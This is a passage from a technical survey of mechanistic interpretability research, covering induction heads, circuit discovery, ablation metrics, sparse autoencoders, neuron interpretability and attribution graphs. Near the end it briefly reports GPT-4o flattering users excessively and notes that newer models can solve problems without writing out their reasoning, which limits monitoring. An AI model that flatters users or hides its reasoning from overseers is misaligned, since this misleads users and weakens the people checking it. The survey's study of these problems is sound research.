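In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the hypothesis using the more common meaning of in-context learning, picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. To find the function-vector heads, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, patched in each head's average output from correct examples, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

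In all 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied, ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads. Some heads scored highly as both types, so the researchers repeated the test while sparing the strongest heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads then did about as little harm as ablating random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. The two research teams had therefore been measuring partly different things under the same name. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads during training, and they speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism.

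By contrast, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, got worse at pattern-matching tasks after an intervention on 1–3% of their induction heads. The intervention blocked only the heads' attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. Yin and Steinhardt think that earlier results of this kind came from heads that also act as function-vector heads. That may be right, but the tasks here depended heavily on repeated patterns, where one would expect induction heads to matter most.

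Later work has also complicated the account of what the heads do. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depends on the few before it. The induction circuit didn't just copy what had followed exact matches. It combined the tokens that had followed every earlier context, with weights that grew exponentially with the overlap:

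$$\text{weight} = e^{\beta \times \text{number of matching tokens}}$$

In this simplest version, every position counts equally. With contexts of two tokens and $\beta = 1$, an exact match gets a weight of 7.4, a half match 2.7 and a complete mismatch 1. As $\beta$ grows, the circuit approaches pure copying. Blending often works better, since exact matches to a long context are rare.

Other components also contribute to copying alongside induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined. In the smallest, ablating the top induction head reduced a copying score by 1.41, but ablating the multilayer perceptron in the same layer reduced it by 2.16.

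### How GPT-2 small chooses "Mary"

Induction heads are one mechanism with many uses. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) instead started from one behaviour and tried to find all the components that produce it. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives something. GPT-2 small gave a higher logit to the correct name than to the other name in 99.3% of these sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

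They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces an activation only along a chosen connection. This let them find the heads that affected the logits directly, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
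| Induction heads | Use this information at the second "John" to signal that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token heads | Give the same signal by attending directly to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" (the S stands for "subject") |
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
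| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name when the usual name movers are missing |

The evidence that the name movers copy names is especially clear. An attention head uses separate weights to determine where it reads from and what it writes. At the end of the sentence, the three name movers gave the correct name an average of 59% of their attention. To test what they write, the researchers calculated each head's output as if it had attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The name movers therefore copy whichever name they attend to, and the earlier heads determine which name that is.

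The S-inhibition heads carry both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. In ordinary sentences these two signals agree, so their effects can't be separated. Wang and colleagues patched in activations where the signals conflicted and found that both affect the name movers, but that position has more influence.

To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces, they mean-ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with an average. They took the averages from sentences with the same structure but three different names, so no name was repeated. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

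This figure covers only the choice between the two names. The averages still contain the information that a name should come next, and the researchers left the multilayer perceptrons intact, although the model can't do the task without them. In a harder test, they removed parts of the circuit and checked whether this affected the circuit and the full model equally. For most sets of heads it did, but a targeted search found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly the entire original logit difference.

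The circuit did yield a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, mentioning Mary twice as well should lead to more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time did not cause a similar increase. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but it is still the kind of prediction an engineer would want from a trace.

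GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, and Wang and colleagues generated all their sentences from 15 templates. Researchers still use the task to test new methods. The behaviour is less uniform than the original figures suggest. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model got only 79.7% of prompts right.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers to check that they had found every head with that function. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads, the backup name movers, took over. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network.

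This is the "either A or B" case from the table, a serious problem for ablation. Both the name movers and their backups look unimportant, because the backups compensate when the name movers are removed and do little otherwise. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers study each component only in the intact model.

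Their solution is to ablate every candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and to score it by how much its effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid \text{name movers removed}) - E(u \mid \text{name movers present})$$

$E$ is the size of the change in the model's output when Gong and colleagues ablate head $u$. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also tried the score on eight other models. Those models have no agreed list of backups to check against, but adding the heads the score selected improved the circuits more than adding random ones did.

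Whether an explanation should include the backups depends on its purpose. If they did little in the run that produced "Mary", an explanation of that token can mostly leave them out. But an engineer who plans to disable the name movers needs to know about the backups, because they will keep the model producing "Mary".

### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on seemingly minor choices of method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit after changing one detail of the method at a time. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average. It rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, and the median went well above 100% when they also restricted ablation to the token positions outside the circuit. This last version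 arguably best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, since they described their circuit in terms of connections and positions.

The circuit's score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100% even though it matches the model on neither prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit did well on average but poorly on many individual sentences. This is a worse defect than a low average for anyone who wants to explain one particular token.

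Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Mean ablation preserves the information that the next word is a name, so it finds the circuit that chooses between names. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must also include the components that lead the model to produce a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit's score means little unless researchers state exactly how they ablated the model. On this view, a set of prompts has no single correct circuit. Separately, several circuits may fit the same behaviour equally well.

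### Automated search and its gradient shortcut

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. An influential method, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the paths between them. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the software starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, it discards the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge as part of the circuit and moves on to the edges that feed into it.

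ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests, which is slow. Edge attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate:

$$s_e \approx \left(h_e^{\text{clean}} - h_e^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_e}$$

$h_e$ is the activation that passes along edge $e$, and $M$ is the logit difference. The bracketed term is how much a patch would change the activation, and the gradient is how sensitive the output is to that change. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model.

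Like input attribution, the shortcut multiplies a difference by a gradient, but it uses activations instead of pixels or words. It also has the same weakness. *Conversations* (2025) uses a version of the shortcut for whole components and takes the gradient from the corrupted run. If the output has levelled off at that point, the gradient and the estimate are both zero, even if a real patch would change the output. A refinement called EAP-IG addresses this by averaging the gradient over points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does.

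The edge scores estimate the effect of an intervention that the researcher could perform, although they come from the kind of gradient method that Olah wanted to set apart from circuit analysis. A list of high-scoring edges is an untested prediction until the researcher patches those edges and confirms the effect, which provides evidence of causes inside the network. The list will also tend to miss dormant backup components, because the gradients are computed while the main components are still working.

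Automated search can produce consistent results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in GPT-2 and three newer models with 3–4 billion weights. Searches on three samples of prompts found largely the same edges. In every model, the smallest circuit to reach 85% of the full model's performance beat a random set of edges of the same size by at least 85 percentage points.

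A circuit can be stable for one kind of prompt and still fail on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied edge attribution patching to several versions of the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, keeping 5% of the edges. The circuit found from ordinary two-person sentences scored −0.62 on three-person sentences. A score of 1 would mean full performance, and a negative score means that the circuit favoured the wrong name. However, the circuit scored only 0.07 on the two-person sentences themselves. The search had barely worked at this size, so the result is weaker evidence about transfer than the −0.62 suggests.

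The size of a circuit depends on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one trained to resist misleading inputs, again on the indirect-object task:

| Required share of performance | Edges, ordinary model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
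| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The two circuits appear to be the same size at a threshold of 85%, but their sizes differ eightfold at 95%. In the ordinary model, the last few percentage points require far more edges than all the earlier ones combined.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that running a search many times and keeping the circuit with the best score can mean discarding a better circuit. Among circuits of the same size from the same search method, the score sometimes ranked one circuit above another that performed better on new prompts. In one group of such misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit performed worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

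### Knowing where a fact is doesn't show where to edit it

Many engineers want a trace so that they can repair a model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the repair should be made at the location the trace identifies. They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completes correctly, such as the country Paris is in. For each fact, they added noise to the subject and patched clean activations back in, layer by layer, to find where restoring them brought back the answer. They then tried edits at nine different layers using ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one multilayer perceptron so that the model gives a new answer.

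The patching results barely predicted where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, their correlation with edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, leaving little variation for patching to predict. But this also counts against the assumption, because engineers can change a fact at layers where patching gives no sign that the model stores it. Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models and datasets. They found a relationship only when they redesigned the editing task to resemble the patching experiment, and even then, ignoring the patching results and always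 editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

The two experiments test different things. Patching shows that restoring an activation at some layer is enough to recover the old answer. An edit succeeds if changing the weights can produce a different answer, which might be possible at many of the layers that information about the fact passes through.

Conversely, researchers can locate a behaviour precisely but be unable to control it from there. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports this for sign errors in language models' mathematics. It argues that an edit tests both whether the researchers have the right location and whether the rest of the network responds to the change as intended. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove that they had the wrong location.

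Localisation sometimes helps with retraining. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used people's corrections of AI agents to retrain several families of models. In the Qwen model, retraining only the layers that causal tests had picked out meant adjusting 3.3 million weights instead of 15 million. The model learned from the corrections almost as well and lost less of its existing ability. But the advantage didn't hold in every family, and two rules for predicting when it would hold both failed on families that hadn't been used to develop them.

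Trying a weak version of the intervention first may be a more reliable guide. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared several ways to predict what happens when researchers push a model's activations in a chosen direction. The response to a small push was by far the best predictor of the response to a larger one. Knowing where the model held the information added little to the predictions.

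## Mapping the steps from prompt to output

Layers and attention heads are large units. If restoring one layer brings back a fact, an engineer still doesn't know what that layer computed, because the same layer also handles grammar, style and thousands of other facts. To write out the steps between "Dallas" and "Austin", researchers need smaller units whose meaning they can state.

### Neurons with several meanings

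The obvious candidates are neurons, the individual numbers in the longer list that a multilayer perceptron computes before compressing the result. Some have a clear meaning, such as a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cars. But Olah's group also found a neuron there that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

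The usual explanation is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a pattern spread over several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

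To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the table and adds up the results. If only "Texas" is active, the activations are 1 and 0. The reading is 1 for "Texas" and −0.5 for the other two, so discarding negative readings leaves only "Texas", at its true strength. If "Texas" and "rhyme" are active together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and both readings are 0.5, half the features' true strength. This arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. Anyone who studied neuron 1 alone would see it react to Texas, rhymes and French, and might conclude it meant nothing.

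### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition is the problem, researchers have to recover the patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that they train for this purpose on the first network's activations. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = g\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

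The function $g$ usually sets negative values to zero. The $W$s and $b$s are numbers learned in training, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the pattern of one feature. In the original design, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once.

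The penalty matters because many descriptions can fit the same activations. In the two-neuron network, the three patterns cancel when added together, so raising all three features by the same amount leaves the activations unchanged. Activations of 0.5 and 0.87 could mean "Texas" and "rhyme" at strength 1 each, or both at strength 3 with "French" at strength 2. The penalty favours the first description, but it also makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the best value of $f$ is $1 - \lambda/2$, or 0.9 if $\lambda$ is 0.2. Several later designs limit the number of active features in other ways.

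Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find, and they name the features afterwards. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that Anthropic, the company he runs, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He suspects that even a small model may have a billion or more.

Such lists may be unreliable. One concept may split into several narrow features, and a general feature may fail to activate on cases that a narrower one has absorbed. The reconstruction is also never perfect. More troublingly, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to neuroscientists who showed photographs to a dead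 salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found apparent responses to human emotions. A random network has learned nothing, so finding features with sensible names isn't enough to show what a trained network computes.

A sparse autoencoder also describes activations at only one place, so the multilayer perceptron's non-linear step still separates the features of one layer from those of the next. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict the perceptron's output from its input, again through a long list of mostly inactive features, so it can replace the perceptron. Anthropic used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to every later layer.

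### Whether neurons were readable all along

Training a substitute is worthwhile only if the network's own neurons are hard to read. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most of them aren't. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, had helped establish the opposite view.

Part of the case concerns InceptionV1, whose cat-and-car neuron Cammarata now thinks was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* had also shown a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second example. When he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas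 almost none had been before.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. If superposition were at work, one would expect the smaller networks to combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of one neuron. He attributes most of the exceptions to neurons that begin detecting additional patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function. His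 Titanic neuron, for instance, also responds weakly to steam engines.

Researchers' reactions to the essay varied widely. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Christopher Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture.

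More systematic evidence followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each studied neuron does, and another model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is much easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage about Utah. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

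In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both a password-cracking tool and the Gospels, and in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than that every neuron has one meaning, because it concerns only what a neuron contributes on one occasion. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact.

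The most informative objection is that nobody could read all the neurons needed to explain one word, even if each had a clear meaning. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out an expert that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule to about 18%.

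In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that neuron descriptions should be tested on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, because we look inside a model mainly to anticipate how it will behave in new situations.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. If so, Cammarata could be right about the neurons even though the information passing between them is still mixed together.

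The most relevant result for tracing comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), in which Arora, Wu and colleagues tested how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next word should be "does", not "do". They looked for a small circuit that was both sufficient and necessary for producing the right verb. Circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, and were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. Neurons had looked far worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the perceptron's compressed output instead of the neurons themselves, which alone made the circuits about 100 times larger.

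The figures of 200 and 286,000 are compatible because they measure different things. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make the model favor one of two verbs, while inneratom-ai counted the neurons needed to keep the model's predictions nearly unchanged across all possible tokens. Someone explaining why a model wrote "does" instead of "do" needs only the first group. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the two verbs to compare are obvious in advance.

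### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the features active on one prompt and how they influence one another and the next token. Lindsey and colleagues used graphs built from trained features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku more than a year before the neuron dispute.

The researchers began by replacing the model's multilayer perceptrons with a cross-layer transcoder that had 30 million features. The transcoder makes mistakes, so for each prompt they calculated the difference between its output and the perceptrons' output at every layer and position, and added it back as an error term. With these corrections, the transcoder reproduces the model's result on that prompt exactly. The error terms have no interpretation, though, so wherever one has a large influence, the graph leaves part of the computation unexplained.

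Attention required a different solution. The researchers kept the model's own attention heads but recorded how much attention each head paid to each token on this prompt, and held those weights fixed. They did the same with the factors the network uses for rescaling. A head with fixed weights only moves information from place to place in set proportions, so everything between one feature and the next reduces to multiplication by constants and addition. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a later target feature $t$ is then

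$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,\bigl(d_s^{\top} J\, e_t\bigr)$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the pattern it writes to the residual stream, and $e_t$ is the pattern the target reads. $J$ describes how the fixed attention and rescaling change the source's signal on its way to the target. If a feature writes to several layers, the software adds up the contributions from each.

Suppose a feature that makes the model more likely to produce "Austin" receives these influences (the numbers are invented):

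| Source | Activation | Strength of connection | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Say a capital | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Dallas | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Error terms | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 5.5 |

Texas supplies 44% of the target's total input. Suppose the target's activation is the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and zero otherwise. With all four sources, its activation is 2.5. Without Texas, the input falls to 3.1 and the activation to 0.1, so removing a 44% contribution eliminates 96% of the activation. The influences add up because the calculation describes one run of the model, but they don't directly give the effect of an intervention.

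Even for a short prompt, a complete graph has too many features to read. The software therefore adds up each feature's influence on the final logit along every path and discards the features and connections that matter least. The researchers then group the remaining features that seem to have similar meanings and roles, so that several features related to Texas become one node labelled "Texas". Both steps lose detail. Many of the discarded features may have little influence individually but a lot together, and other researchers might have grouped the features differently.

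Finally, they test the graph in Claude itself. The substitute could reach the same answer through different steps, so until this test the graph is only a hypothesis about Claude. They suppress or strengthen a group of features, run the model, and check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. This is the same kind of causal test as activation patching, but it changes a named group of features instead of a head or a layer.

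Fixing the attention weights is a serious limitation because the graph then can't explain why a head attends to a particular token. In the sentence about Mary and John, most of the computation serves to make the name movers attend to "Mary". An attribution graph would show information about Mary reaching the end of the sentence, but would leave out that computation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later extended the method to show which pairs of features led a head to attend to a given token.

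The error terms can also make a graph look more complete than it is. In the methods paper that accompanied the study, Anthropic's researchers reported that without corrections, the substitute matched the output of the model it imitated in only about half of cases. Because a graph can be accurate yet too messy to understand, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from an even smaller share of prompts, about a quarter, and the cases they published are from that group.

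### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

For the Dallas prompt, the graph has two branches. On one, features for "capital" and "state" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", which raises the logits of capital cities in general. On the other, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". The two branches meet in a group labelled "say Austin", which raises the logit for "Austin". The shortcut is a weaker direct connection from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which may reflect how often the two cities appear together in text.

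If the "Texas" group supplies only the place and the other branch supplies the request for a capital, then replacing the place should produce the new place's capital and leave everything else unchanged. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for British Columbia produced "Victoria", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". Some features had to be inserted more strongly than others, so they aren't perfectly interchangeable. But a model that had merely memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to respond this way.

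Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit among the neurons of a Llama model. Small sets of neurons mapped the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. Because they used a different model and trained no substitute for it, the Texas step is unlikely to be an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder.

### A rhyme prepared in advance

In the Dallas example, the word of interest comes right after the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a rhyming couplet, and looked at the word that would end its second line. They gave Claude the opening "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

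Although Claude writes one token at a time, the graph supported the view that it settled on a rhyme first and wrote the second line towards it, rather than looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features that respond to the sound at the end of "grab it" had helped activate them. The "rabbit" features then influenced the last word and some of the words before it, such as "like".

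When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, Claude wrote one in which "green" made sense as the last word, even though it doesn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, such interventions changed the last word as intended in 70% of cases.

The candidate word therefore helps determine the words that lead up to it. The experiments don't show that Claude works out the whole line beforehand. The intervention failed in 30% of cases, which suggests that Claude can abandon a candidate or that the features were only part of the cause. The experiments also concern a form with strict rules, where it is unusually useful to have a suitable last word early on.

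### Outputs longer than one token

An attribution graph explains one token, but most answers have hundreds. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the log probability of the whole answer is a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token needs its own graph, which depends on everything the model has already written, so a 300-token answer would need 300 graphs. Most would be for commas, word endings and grammar, so the researcher would have to choose which tokens to study. A sensible choice is a token, such as "not", where a likely alternative would have changed the rest of the answer.

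A graph also treats the earlier tokens as given. If the model answers the Dallas question by first writing "Dallas is in Texas", then "Texas" becomes part of the input, and a graph for the later word "Austin" can start from it. That graph would be correct but would leave out the interesting step, which happened when the model wrote "Texas". A full account has to join the graphs for "Texas" and "Austin" and note that sampling "Texas" involved chance.

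An earlier computation can affect a later token through the text, as with "Texas", or through activations at earlier positions, which attention heads can still read when the model processes later tokens. The rhyme depended on those activations, since the word "rabbit" did not appear in the text until the end. Someone who had only the text could not have told whether the model had planned the rhyme or reached it by chance.

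Researchers can't trace the original model's steps by letting the substitute write the whole answer, because the substitute drifts from the original too quickly. If it matched the original's choice on half of all tokens, and the matches were independent, it would match ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. The error terms don't help, because they are valid only for the text on which the researchers computed them.

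Researchers can learn more by intervening early and letting the original model keep writing, as in the rhyme experiments. In an extreme example, Amodei describes how Anthropic created "Golden Gate Claude" by amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This shows that a feature can influence long outputs, but it doesn't show the steps involved. Once the first word changes, every later word follows a different text, so the feature's direct effect is mixed with the effect of the changed text. Researchers could separate the two by holding the original text fixed and measuring how the intervention changes the probability of each token, but then they wouldn't see what the model would have written with the intervention.

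Another approach gives up the detail of single tokens to look for features of a whole turn in a conversation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced turn-averaged sparse autoencoders for this purpose in June 2026, though the team asks readers to treat the results as informal and preliminary. An average could show that a long answer was evasive or concerned with deception throughout, but averaging removes the order of the tokens, so it can't show which step led to which.

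By late 2026, these methods provided good evidence about selected moments in a long output and about influences that persist through it, but none gave a step-by-step account of the whole output. Reading the model's written reasoning is a poor substitute, because the steps that most need tracing may not be written down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

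### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

If tracing one word takes this much work, a complete account of a large model may be infeasible. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should stop aiming for one. They compare AI models to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

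Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that an advanced model can't be compressed into an explanation a person could use. The model's weights fill a terabyte or more, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation can describe the general pattern, but it leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

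Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor record and conclude that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent". DeepMind researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and a slight change in the task's format made their explanation less accurate. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

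The compression argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but the Dallas graph covers only a single prompt. Most of what the model has learned is irrelevant to that prompt, so the graph can be small without implying that the model is simple. A complete map could also be useful even if no one could take it all in, as a road atlas is. Goodfire's AI agents can already write descriptions of neurons and test them. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because pruning removes the many weak influences that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind. inneratom-ai's count of 286,000 neurons per token suggests that larger models have more of these influences.

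Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This also counts as mechanistic interpretability by Barez and colleagues' criteria. The disagreement is therefore more about how finely to divide a model's internals than about whether to examine them.

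Potts (2025) answers several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, including those who think large networks can't be understood. Potts replies that people designed and built these systems, which are closed and deterministic. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. The comparison is encouraging but doesn't fully answer the sceptics, since biologists have had to accept explanations at many levels, which is what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

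Potts's reply about the field's track record is stronger. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting an image classifier to build a better one. The discovery of induction heads led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to transformers. Research on how transformers represent word order helped engineers design models that can handle very long texts. But Potts counts any analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, and much of this work didn't involve tracing. The examples are better evidence that studying networks is useful than that reverse-engineering them is.

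On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that caused the flattery. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

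By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey, is that investigations of misbehaving models increasingly depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator can try to answer that for one action without mapping the whole network.

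## Describing internal states in human concepts

An investigator who asks what a model was "thinking" wants an answer in words, but the model's internals are lists of numbers. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders find features and then name them. Others choose a concept in advance and look for it in the network, or use software to turn the activations directly into words.

### Looking for a concept with a probe

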